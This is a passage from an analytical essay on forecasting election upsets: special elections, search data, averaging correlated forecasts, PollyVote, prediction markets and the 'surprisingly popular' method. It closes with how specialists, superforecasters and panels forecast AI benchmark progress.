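Party canvassers collect local information more methodically. They record how people say they will vote, which can give a campaign thousands of answers from one town. But a party usually sends them to people it thinks are sympathetic, and some residents will agree with whoever is at the door to end the conversation. Comparing the answers with those from the same streets before the last election would remove some of this bias. Only the party can do that, and parties rarely publish their canvass data unless the results are favorable.

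Outsiders therefore have mostly anecdotal evidence, and it is mixed. Before the Brexit referendum, several Labour politicians came back from northern England worried that their usual voters were backing Leave, and they were right. A year later, many Labour canvassers reported hostility to their leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and the party prepared to lose seats, but it gained 30.

Jon Ralston, a Nevada journalist, follows the state's daily count of early votes and publishes his predicted winners before election day. In 2022 the polling averages had Senator Catherine Cortez Masto slightly behind, but Ralston predicted that she would keep her seat, and she did. In 2024 he predicted that Harris would win Nevada by 0.3 points, but Trump won it by 3. Ralston deserves more attention than someone known for one correct call, because he makes a forecast at every election and his misses are on record too.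 Few states have a comparable forecaster.

### Early votes, registration and small donations

Early-vote counts show how many registered Democrats and Republicans have voted so far, but not whom they chose or how many others will vote on election day. Voting habits also change between elections. In 2020 far more Democrats than Republicans voted by post because of the pandemic, and by 2024 Republicans were urging their supporters to vote early. A Republican gain in early votes could therefore have come from new voters or from people who would otherwise have voted on election day.

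A start-up called VoteCastr tried to deal with this in 2016 by combining early votes with models of individual voters and turnout observed at selected precincts. *Polls Got the Election Wrong; Some Analytic Models Got It Right* (Raphael, 2016) reports that its final prediction had Clinton ahead in seven states: Florida, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Ohio, New Hampshire, Iowa and Nevada. She won only New Hampshire and Nevada. VoteCastr had observations from many places, recorded in advance, and still didn't predict the upset. It had to use models to estimate how each type of person would vote, and these presumably went wrong in much the same way as the polls.

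One advantage of party registration figures is that officials publish them regularly for whole states. In Pennsylvania, the Democrats' lead among registered voters fell from more than 900,000 in 2016 to about 700,000 in 2020 and under 300,000 in 2024. Trump won the state in 2016, lost it to Biden in 2020 and won it again in 2024. The Democrats' lead shrank before both the 2020 and 2024 elections, so the direction of the change couldn't show who would win. Many of the people who switched parties had probably been voting Republican for years, so registration tends to lag behind changes in how people vote.

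Small donations can reflect enthusiasm for a candidate, but they can wrongly suggest a coming upset because the donors can live anywhere. In 2020, Democrats across the country gave to Senate candidates Jaime Harrison in South Carolina and Amy McGrath in Kentucky. Both raised extraordinary sums in Republican states, but Harrison lost by 10 points and McGrath by almost 20.

Enthusiasm is easier to interpret when a survey measures it on both sides. Keeter (2026) notes in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that polls consistently found Democratic supporters more interested in the midterms and more likely to vote than Republicans. That pointed in the right direction, and Democrats did even better than the same polls suggested. This is only one election, but pollsters collected the evidence nationwide before anybody knew the result.

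### Special elections, from anecdote to record

A special election (a by-election in Britain) fills a seat that falls vacant between regular elections. Officials count and publish every result, so nobody has to rely on memory. The results also record votes rather than intentions, so they show which side's supporters are turning out.

A single by-election result can mislead badly. In February 2017, the Conservatives took Copeland from Labour, the first by-election gain by a governing party since 1982. The win seemed to confirm talk of a Conservative landslide, but the party lost its majority in the general election that June.

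A seat changing hands in a special election doesn't necessarily mean much either. The Center for Politics cites a list of 247 special elections to the US House of Representatives between 1961 and 2017. The seat changed parties in only 47 of them, and 35 of those changes went against the president's party. Midterms usually go against the president's party too, so a flip in that direction adds little to what a forecaster should already expect.

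It is better to count every special election and measure how far the vote moved from the last presidential result in the same district. *Special elections are closely correlated with the House popular vote* (Daily Kos, 2023) describes how the site's election analysts began doing this. In December 2016, a Democrat running for the Iowa state senate did 31 points better than Clinton had in the same district. Another Iowa Democrat did 34 points better a month later, and after a third such result, in Minnesota, the analysts started a spreadsheet.

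A party's gain in each contest is its new margin minus its last presidential margin in that district. For example, a Democrat who loses by 5 points in a district Trump won by 25 has gained 20 points. The average of these gains is the national swing, and adding it to the party's last national presidential margin gives an estimate of the party's national lead.

*100+ specials since Trump's return show Democrats in good position* (Donner, 2026) applied this method in August 2026, eleven weeks before the vote, to 110 special elections held since January 2025. On average, Democrats had run 12.5 points ahead of Harris's margins and 8.4 points ahead of Biden's. Harris lost the national vote by about 1.5 points and Biden won it by 4.5, so the two comparisons give Democratic leads of 11.0 and 12.9 points, an average of about 12. On 20 October, *Special elections show Democrats headed for a year as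 good as 2018* (Kessler, 2026) also concluded that conditions for the Democrats were at least as good as in 2018.

By 2 December the Democrats had won at least 258 of the 435 House seats (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026) and led the national House vote by 14.2 points (Political Wire, *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing*, 2026). The special elections had therefore missed the margin by about 2 points and the polls by about 5. If Morris is right that the pollsters' likely-voter filters discounted too many Democrats, this difference makes sense, because a special election needs no filter.

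Earlier elections are less encouraging. The table adds the 2026 numbers to Cook Political Report figures reprinted in *Which Is a Better Bellwether*. Positive numbers are Democratic leads or gains. The implied lead is the swing plus the last presidential margin. The 2026 implied lead uses only Harris's margin, so it is a point below Donner's figure.

| Year | Generic ballot | Swing in special elections | Implied national lead | Actual House vote |
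|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | −3.7 | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| 2024 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 8.0 | −2.7 |
| 2026 | 9 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 14.2 |

The swing in special elections measures change from the previous presidential margin, so predicting the House vote requires adding that margin back. Calculated this way, special elections clearly beat the generic ballot polls only in 2026. People often compare the raw swing directly with the House vote instead, and by that measure special elections also beat the polls in 2020 and 2022. The raw swing looked accurate in those two years partly because leaving out the Democrats' previous presidential margin happened to cancel a Democratic bias in the special elections.

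The bias probably comes from who votes. Graduates are more likely than others to vote in a minor contest in, say, March, and they have moved towards the Democrats since Trump entered politics. Daily Kos estimates that if graduates are twice as likely as other presidential voters to turn out, Democrats will look about 3 points too strong.

Donner knew this and warned in August that the gap might be slightly bigger than before, though he also thought demoralised Trump voters might stay at home. From 2018 to 2022, the lead implied by special elections was about 4 points too Democratic each time. Subtracting 4 points from Donner's 12 would have given a forecast lead of 8, which is further from the result than the polls were. The special elections were more accurate in 2026 without a correction for their known bias, so their success was at least partly luck.

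Special elections were most misleading in 2024, when Democrats did well in them and then lost both the presidency and the national House vote. The magazine *Governing* suggests that special elections may predict midterms better than presidential contests because special elections and midterms both attract fewer but more engaged voters. *Special Occasions?* (Hunt, 2026) supports this with results from 2014 to 2026. It finds that special elections reflect the following general election best in midterm years and in competitive districts, but warns strongly against relying on them alone.

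The choice of dates also matters. MultiState's *Special Election Swing Analysis* puts the median swing to the Democrats in 2018 at 18.1 points from January to April but only 2.0 from May to October, so a commentator could have predicted either a rout or a disappointment depending on the period used. Kessler also warns against picking individual contests, and adds that the Democrats' best run of the past decade went almost unnoticed at the time. In 2026 the estimate stayed fairly steady throughout, which made it easier to trust.

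A modest adjustment to the polls would have been reasonable before the 2026 midterms. The polls had the Democrats ahead by 9 points and the special elections had them ahead by 12, so a reader might have split the difference and moved every race 1.5 points towards the Democrats. In the Texas governor's race, which the Democrat won, that would have cut the Republican's lead from 2.3 points to 0.8 and raised the Democrat's chance of winning from 32 percent to about 44. In 2024, the same rule would have moved the polls almost 4 points further in the wrong direction.

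### Searches and social media

In 2024, Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, tracked online searches for campaign merchandise, which is much like counting yard signs in every town at once. Boise State Public Radio's *Forget the polls* (2024) reported before the vote that 76 percent of searches for yard signs were for Harris and 24 percent for Trump. Harris had about 70 percent of these searches in Arizona and Nevada, but she lost both states. Biden had also led these searches in 2020, when he won.

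Bari said that the search numbers measured enthusiasm and didn't predict results. They also varied by product. Trump had 95 percent of the searches for hats in Nevada, so someone choosing a measure after the election could have claimed that hat searches predicted the result. The numbers may also have depended on how new the candidate was. Before Harris entered the race, Trump led Biden in sign searches by 74 percent to 26. Harris's supporters needed new signs, while Trump's may already have had them from his earlier campaigns.

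The system most often credited with predicting the 2016 result is MogIA, from the Indian start-up Genic AI. Raphael reports that on 28 October it predicted a Trump victory, after analysing over 20 million data points from Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Google. It deserves credit for making the prediction before the election, but engagement isn't the same as support. Someone who shares a Trump post to mock it adds as much to his total as an admirer does, and Trump attracted an unusual amount of both mockery and admiration. Many people were counting posts and searches in 2016, so one correct prediction could easily be luck.

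In Australia, Bela Stantic, who studies large data sets at Griffith University, was credited with using social media comments to foresee the Coalition's surprise win in 2019, and with predicting Brexit and Trump's win. Neither he nor Genic AI seems to have published a complete list of forecasts, including misses, so others can't tell how often either method warns of an upset that doesn't happen, or whether it has kept working since.

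In 2012 the computer scientist Daniel Gayo-Avello reviewed the research on predicting elections from Twitter and found that nearly all the "predictions" had appeared after the vote, when a researcher can choose the dates, keywords and parties that give a good fit. Few researchers checked whether their method beat predicting that the incumbent would win. Software for judging whether a tweet was favourable did little better than chance on political messages. Researchers also seldom corrected for organised propaganda or for Twitter users being younger and more urban than voters. Gayo-Avello's own analysis of tweets from 2008 had Obama winning Texas, which he lost by 12 points.

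Which parties are counted can greatly affect how well tweets match election results. A widely cited study of the 2009 German election found that each party's share of tweets closely matched its share of the vote. Other researchers repeated the count with the Pirate Party, a small internet-rights party that the study had left out. The Pirates had the largest share of tweets but won 2 percent of the vote.

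## Combining the sources into one probability

On the eve of a vote, a polling average, a market price, a forecast model and an expert panel may all give different numbers. A reader can average them instead of choosing one. People who chose the source that did best last time were wrong with Norpoth's model in 2020 but right with AtlasIntel's polls in 2026.

### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose one forecast gives a candidate 52 percent of the vote, another gives her 48.5, and she gets 51. The forecasts miss by 1 point and 2.5 points in opposite directions. Their average, 50.25, misses by 0.75, less than either forecast. In the 2018 comparison of experts and polls, Graefe cites the general rule that if the result falls between two forecasts, their average beats the better one as long as the worse one's error is less than three times as large. With misses of 1 and 3 points in opposite directions,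 the average misses by 1, the same as the better forecast.

If the forecasts had been 52 and 54, both would have been too high, by 1 and 3 points, and their average would have been too high by 2. Averaging would have protected the reader from relying on the 54 alone, but the errors would not have cancelled, because both were in the same direction. Adding more sources to an average does not remove an error they all share.

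This is the problem of states that go wrong together, and the same calculation applies. Take *n* sources whose errors all have the same variance σ², with a correlation of *r* between the errors of any two (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The average has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while *k* independent sources would give σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the *n* sources are worth:

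effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Four sources with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 4/(1 + 3 × 0.7) = 4/3.1, or about 1.3 independent ones.

| Number of sources | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) made the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

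An inaccurate source can therefore be worth adding if its errors are unrelated to the others'. If three sources each have errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the correlation between any two sources' errors is 0.7, the error of their equally weighted average has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Adding a fourth source of the same kind reduces this only to 4.4. Adding a source with independent errors instead reduces it to 4.2, even if that source's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

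Nobody knows *r* precisely for election forecasts, because there are too few elections to measure it. It is probably high for polls, experts and markets, since experts and traders read the polls.

### What fundamentals added

To test whether a less accurate but different source is worth including, Graefe added a forecast based on fundamentals. It averaged five published models, none of which used polls of the candidates. Its average error was 3.2 points of vote share, more than twice that of the experts or the polls.

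| Forecast, US presidential elections 2004–2016 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 3.2 points |
| Typical expert | 1.6 |
| Polling average | 1.5 |
| Polls and expert, averaged | 1.4 |
| Polls, expert and fundamentals, averaged | 1.2 |

Averaging the polls with an expert's forecast reduced error by only 5 percent compared with the polls alone. Adding fundamentals to the average made its error 19 percent lower than the polls' and 24 percent lower than the typical expert's.

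These gains come from only four elections, and the three-way average beat both the polls and the experts in just two of them. The fundamentals were too favourable to the Republicans every time. This helped in 2004 and 2016, when the polls and experts were too favourable to the Democrats, but in 2008 and 2012 all three erred in the same direction. A source that always leans one way will offset the polls' error about half the time, even if it contains little information. Still, 2016 is encouraging, because the fundamentals pointed away from the consensus before an upset and the experts seem to have ignored them.

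### PollyVote in 2016 and 2024

PollyVote has averaged forecasts of American presidential elections since 2004. Shortly before the 2016 vote, *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2016 American Presidential Election* (2016) noted that PollyVote had never predicted the wrong winner. But that record covered three elections, and the final polls had favoured the winner in all of them.

In 2016 PollyVote averaged six kinds of forecast. The Conversation's *The madness of crowds, polls and experts confirmed by Trump victory* (2016) gives the final forecasts of Clinton's share of the two-party vote. Her actual share was 51.1 percent.

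| Component | Clinton's forecast share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa prediction market | 54.6% | +3.5 points |
| Index models | 53.5% | +2.4 |
| Experts | 52.2% | +1.1 |
| Expectation questions | 52.2% | +1.1 |
| Polls | 52.0% | +0.9 |
| Econometric models | 50.2% | −0.9 |
| PollyVote | 52.5% | +1.4 |

PollyVote missed the vote share by less than 1.5 points, while its six components missed by 1.65 points on average, so combining them removed only a small part of the error. Five of the six were too high, so their errors could cancel only slightly. The Conversation concludes that the method failed as badly as any of its components. That is too harsh on vote share, since PollyVote was closer than two of the six.

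PollyVote also named the right winner of the popular vote, but its forecast misled people about the presidency because the popular vote doesn't decide it. Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin together were about 2.7 points more favourable to Trump than the country was, so PollyVote's 5-point national lead for Clinton implied a lead of only about 2.3 points there. If the error has a standard deviation of 5 points, a candidate trailing by 2.3 points has a 32 percent chance of winning. Nobody knew beforehand how much those states would differ from the country, but readers who took the 5-point lead as Clinton's margin of safety were assuming no difference.

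PollyVote made three changes after 2016. It put markets, experts and expectation questions into a single group, because their forecasts had made up half of the average. It sorted the models by the kind of information they use. And it added "naive" forecasts, which ignore the current campaign. PollyVote's *Naive forecast* explains that these are the average of two numbers. One is always 50 percent. The other comes from a formula by Norpoth that uses only the Democrats' shares in the last two elections:

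V = 50.4 + 0.46 × (last share) − 0.49 × (share before that)

The 2016 figures can be roughly regrouped into four forecasts. Obama's 52.0 percent in 2012 and 53.7 percent in 2008 give 48.0 by the formula, so the naive forecast is 49.0. The polls are at 52.0, the models average 51.9 and the expectations group averages 53.0. The average of all four is 51.5 percent, only 0.4 points from the result. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the naive forecast, since the other three average 52.3.

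This looks like a good repair, but its designers already knew the 2016 result. Graefe (2023) reports in *Embrace the differences* that the new method's error averaged 0.8 points over the last 100 days of the five campaigns from 2004 to 2020, 8 percent less than the old method's. PollyVote made the changes after four of those five elections. Like the equation for expectation questions, a forecast pulled towards 50 percent will also do well as long as elections stay close.

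The 2024 election was a proper test of the new method. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) reports the forecast as of 8 October, four weeks before the vote. PollyVote predicted that Harris would receive 50.8 percent of the two-party vote and gave her a 65 percent chance of winning the popular vote. This time it also forecast the Electoral College, giving her a 56 percent chance of winning and predicting 276 votes to 262. She received 49.2 percent of the two-party vote and lost both the popular vote and the Electoral College. The Brier scores for the two probabilities are 0.42 and 0.31, both worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

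All four groups of forecasts overestimated Harris. The polls missed by 2.3 points, expectations by 2.0, models by 1.2 and naive forecasts by 0.7. Because all the errors were in the same direction, the combined forecast's error was their average, 1.6 points. The combined forecast was more accurate than the polls, but the naive forecasts were the most accurate even though they used the least information.

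Within the expectations group, the questions about who would win gave Harris 49.5 percent, very close to the result. Graefe noticed this in October and wrote that the polls might be overestimating her lead, but still thought a Trump win in the popular vote was unlikely. This was a sensible way to use a source that differed from the others, because these questions had been the most accurate single component from 2004 to 2020 and respondents were plausibly judging from people they knew. A reader who relied on them alone would have done better in 2024, but in 2016 they had put Clinton more than a point too high.

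### Is a market needed?

Economists often argue that trading combines people's knowledge better than asking for their opinions, because traders have something to lose. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods using the same people.

The researchers ran their experiment during the forecasting tournament that produced the superforecasters. They had 535 volunteers trade on 113 yes-or-no questions about world events, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election. Before placing an order, each trader had to state the chance of the event on a scale from 0 to 100. They then combined these stated probabilities with a formula whose settings came from earlier years of the tournament, so they couldn't tune it to the results.

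The table gives the Brier scores, halved from the paper's scale of 0 to 2 so that a constant forecast of 50 percent would score the usual 0.25. The first four rows add one step of the formula at a time.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.142 |
| Using only the most recent fifth | 0.125 |
| Also giving more weight to people with good records | 0.109 |
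| Also pushing the average away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the full formula | 0.105 |

The simple average was clearly worse than the market price. The full formula scored about 7 percent better than the price by these figures (the paper's text gives 12 percent), but chance could explain that difference. The evidence is firmer for averaging the formula's estimate with the price, because this combination beat the price alone on 85 percent of the questions. The traders apparently knew things that the price didn't reflect.

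The experiment doesn't quite show that a market is unnecessary, because the traders could see the prices when they stated their beliefs, so some of the market's information must have ended up in their answers. The traders were also unusually well educated and weren't paid according to their profits, so the experiment didn't test a market like Polymarket.

Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, avoided the first problem by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to either trade or state probabilities. Again, market prices beat the simple average of the stated probabilities. But according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the most accurate forecasts came from teams of up to 15 people who stated probabilities, once the researchers gave more weight to those with better records. Bloomberg (2026) describes a later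 comparison in which superforecaster teams also scored better than Polymarket prices.

A market isn't essential, but an ordinary survey average is a poor substitute. Matching the market required people who updated their forecasts and a record of each person's accuracy on earlier questions. Dana and colleagues found that people's stated probabilities were more accurate than market prices months before a question closed, or when few people were trading, but that prices were more accurate just before closing.

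### Pushing an average away from 50 percent

The last step in that formula, which forecasters call extremizing, rests on the idea that each person has only part of the evidence. Suppose a race starts out even, and two people each find a separate piece of evidence that makes the favourite's chance 70 percent. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and get 84 percent. The average of the two forecasts is only 70, so it needs a push. For an average probability *p*, Dana and colleagues used:

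adjusted probability = *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

This turns 70 percent into 84 percent and leaves 50 percent unchanged. It is right for the two people in the example, but if both had read the same poll, they would have only one piece of evidence between them and the answer should stay at 70 percent.

Election forecasters mostly read the same polls, so extremizing is risky before a possible upset. The crowd on Good Judgment Open gave Trump a 24 percent chance in 2016. The extremizing formula would have cut that to 9 percent and worsened the Brier score from 0.58 to 0.83. It also did not improve the accuracy of the market prices in the experiment.

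### Weighting by past record

A plain average gives ten people who know something little influence if the other ninety don't. To correct for this, Dana and colleagues gave the worst forecaster a weight of 0.1 and the best a weight of 1, then raised the weights to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst. This worked because everyone had answered many questions with known results.

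Election forecasting methods have far shorter records, so weights based on those records would mostly reflect luck. Graefe cites two studies in which the methods or models that were more accurate in past elections tended to be less accurate in later ones. *Combining forecasts* (2014), which describes PollyVote, cites a review of more than 200 papers that found equal weights hard to beat.

Forecasters can also ask each survey respondent several questions and weight the answers. Olsson and colleagues tested a weighting method designed to estimate how much of the respondents' evidence is independent and how much is shared. Prelec (2022), describing the same work, says that the method usually puts about 65 percent of the weight on the social-circle question, 25 percent on the expected winner and 10 percent on people's own voting intentions. In large national samples before the 2018 and 2020 American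 elections, the team's preregistered forecasts beat those based on own intentions alone. These weights apply to questions within one survey, so they don't mean that a single social-circle survey should count for more than an average of many polls.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Sometimes a minority knows the right answer but has no track record to identify it as reliable. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking everyone for their own answer and for the percentage of people they expect to give each answer. The method then selects the answer that more people give than the group predicted, which may well be the minority's.

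Suppose ten local reporters say whether a mayor will win re-election. Seven say yes, and each predicts that 90 percent of the group will say yes. The other three say no because they have heard that a large union is about to abandon the mayor. They know that few people have heard the news, so they predict that 80 percent will say yes.

The average prediction for "yes" is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 percent, but only 70 percent say it. "No" is surprisingly popular because 30 percent say it, compared with a predicted 13 percent, so the method forecasts that the mayor will lose. If the seven had predicted 60 percent for "yes" and the three had predicted 70, the average would have been 63 percent. "Yes" would then have been more popular than predicted, and the method would have given the same forecast as the majority.

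Prelec and colleagues use the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania to explain why this can work. Many people wrongly think it is. Suppose 90 percent of people would say yes if it were the capital, and 60 percent say yes given that it isn't. People who know these percentages but aren't sure whether it is the capital will predict a figure between 60 and 90 percent. The actual figure is 60, so "yes" is less common than predicted and the method picks "no", which is correct.

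The method made 21 percent fewer errors than majority vote across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge. Every question had an answer that some respondents could already know. Prelec and colleagues warn that the answer that best fits the available evidence may still be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

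An election is a harder test because nobody knows the result beforehand. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the method five days before the 2018 American midterms. They analysed answers from 309 people on Mechanical Turk about 110 House, Senate and governor's races. Each person predicted 25 races and guessed how many others would agree. The table shows how many races each method predicted correctly, with half a point for a tie.

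| Whose predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 87 | 88 |
| People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 85 | 79 |
| People with full marks on a politics quiz | 87.5 | 91 |

FiveThirtyEight called 95 of the 110 races correctly. The method got a few more races right among people who had shown some knowledge, but six fewer among those who only claimed it. Rutchick and colleagues found similarly small gains among knowledgeable people predicting football and basketball games. A difference of three or four races out of 110 could easily be luck, and nobody seems to have tested the method on a set of upsets.

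The method will probably also produce false alarms, because it can't tell well-informed dissent from loyalty. Suppose 35 percent of a group support the underdog and, out of hope, all say that their candidate will win. Everyone has seen the polls, so the group predicts on average that only 20 percent will say this. The underdog is then surprisingly popular, although nobody has inside knowledge. The method also names a winner without giving a probability, so it seems best to use its result as a reason to find out what the minority knows.

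### A worked case

Suppose a governor faces one challenger, and the vote is tomorrow. The polling average has them tied, but a prediction market gives the governor an 80 percent chance of winning. A survey that asked 1,000 people how their friends would vote has the challenger ahead by 6 points. These figures are invented, but Brazil's 2026 runoff had a similar gap between the polls and the market price.

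The polls are a useful starting point because the other sources partly depend on them. If the polls show a tie, each candidate has a 50 percent chance of winning. The error in the polling lead has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

Averaging the market price with the polls requires first converting it into a lead. With the same standard deviation, an 80 percent chance corresponds to a governor's lead of 0.84 × 5 = 4.2 points. The traders have seen the tied polls, so they must believe that the polls understate the governor by about that much. If a scandal about the challenger broke yesterday, after the pollsters finished interviewing, the price may well be the better guide. But if there is no such news, and commentators simply keep repeating that the polls understated the governor's party last time, that is a weak reason to expect the same error again.

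The social-circle survey needs a correction for its usual lean. Suppose an identically worded question was too favourable to the challenger's party by 2 points at one earlier election and 4 at another. Subtracting the average of 3 leaves the challenger ahead by 3 points. Two elections provide little evidence for a correction, but making none would assume that the survey has no lean, which fits the results of those elections even less well.

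The polling average gets half the weight because it contains many surveys. The market and the social-circle result get a quarter each, because the market partly repeats the polls and the social-circle result is a single survey. These weights are a judgement, and equal weights would be just as easy to defend.

| Source | Reported figure | Governor's lead after adjustment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
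| Polling average | Tied | 0 | 1/2 |
| Market | 80% for the governor | +4.2 | 1/4 |
| Social-circle survey | Challenger ahead by 6 | −3.0 | 1/4 |
| Combined | | +0.3 | |

A lead of 0.3 points gives the governor a 52 percent chance. Equal weights would make it 53 percent. Giving half the weight to the market and a quarter to each of the others would make it 61, and giving half to the social-circle survey would make it 46. None of these is near 80. If the choice of weights had moved the answer from 30 percent to 80, the evidence couldn't have settled much.

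The sources also disagree more than expected. If their errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.7, two of them will typically differ by about 4 points (5 × √(2 × 0.3) = 3.9), but the market and the social-circle survey differ by 7.2. At least one source seems likely to be less accurate than assumed. Their errors could instead be less correlated, which would make the average more accurate, but this seems less likely because traders and survey respondents have seen the same polls. The possible inaccuracy is a reason to widen the standard deviation to 7 points, which changes the market's implied lead to 5.9 points, the combined lead to 0.7, and the governor's chance to 54 percent.

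Using the larger figure hardly changes the probability here because the race is so close, but it would noticeably reduce a clear leader's chance. Disagreement justifies the larger figure when it lasts for weeks, matches a difference in method, or is too big for sampling error to explain. One stray poll among ten doesn't justify it, and neither does a gap of 2 or 3 cents between exchanges.

Under the Brier score, the market's 80 percent would be a better forecast than 54 percent only if the governor's real chance was above 67 percent, the midpoint between the two. A second exchange at 81 percent would add little support for the market's number, and even a fairly inaccurate forecast based on fundamentals would be more useful.

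Suppose instead that all three sources had put the governor 4 points ahead. Treating them as independent would reduce the standard deviation from 5 points to 2.9 and give the governor a 92 percent chance of winning. With a correlation of 0.7, the three provide only as much information as 1.25 independent sources. The standard deviation then falls only to 4.5 points, and the governor's chance is 81 percent, compared with 79 percent from the polls alone.

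## Which sources foresaw surprises in AI

Election forecasts can be checked within days of the vote, but many AI forecasts concern the 2040s or events that nobody has defined precisely. Some do have a date and a clear result, such as a score on a published test, a medal or a company's revenue. With these, as with election upsets, we can check which sources gave a higher probability beforehand to results that surprised most forecasters.

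The comparison also has to include forecasts that predicted advances too early. A source that always predicts rapid progress will predict every rapid advance, just as a survey that leans Republican will predict every Republican upset.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score a year later on MATH, a test of competition math problems. The forecasters expected about 13 percent, but a Google model scored 50 percent.

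### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

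| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The results surprised both groups, but the specialists gave each of the four a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. All four came from the same advance in language models, so they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Together, they favor the specialists' forecasts by a factor that is probably nearer to three than to the 65 or so we would get by treating them as independent.

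Specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, but there their optimism made their forecasts worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field whether or not it comes. If so, their better record on AI is partly luck, because AI happened to progress quickly.

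Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about numbers that change slowly. But a forecaster who always predicts no change will never foresee a surprise, so a good average score across many questions doesn't show that a source is useful for foreseeing surprises.

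The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend.

### A panel of specialists, superforecasters and the public

In the summer of 2025 the institute began asking similar groups about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this project, known as LEAP. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The others were economists or worked in industry or at policy think tanks, so the experts had quite different knowledge.

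The panel's forecasts soon began to look too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

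A reader of that article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The jump was real, but reporting it in percentages makes it look larger.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do, estimates the length of software tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Most forecasters expected that length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

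Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that specialists underestimated it less, and that mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. He argued in March 2025 that AI might match people across most tasks by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that sceptics were wrong. But he also scores his own forecasts, and two of the five were far too low.

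The ranking of groups may matter less than it seems, because forecasts can vary much more within a group than between groups. The institute finds that experts and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts, and that experts expect more progress when the two differ. On the programming test, however, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030, nearly double the median expert's forecast. A reader who trusted those superforecasters would have been less surprised than one who trusted experts in general, but nobody could yet have identified them from their track records.

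The panel's later forecasts will take longer to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave, from June 2026, which repeated a first-wave question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how people changed their minds, but not whether their forecasts are accurate.

### Surveys of researchers, and Metaculus

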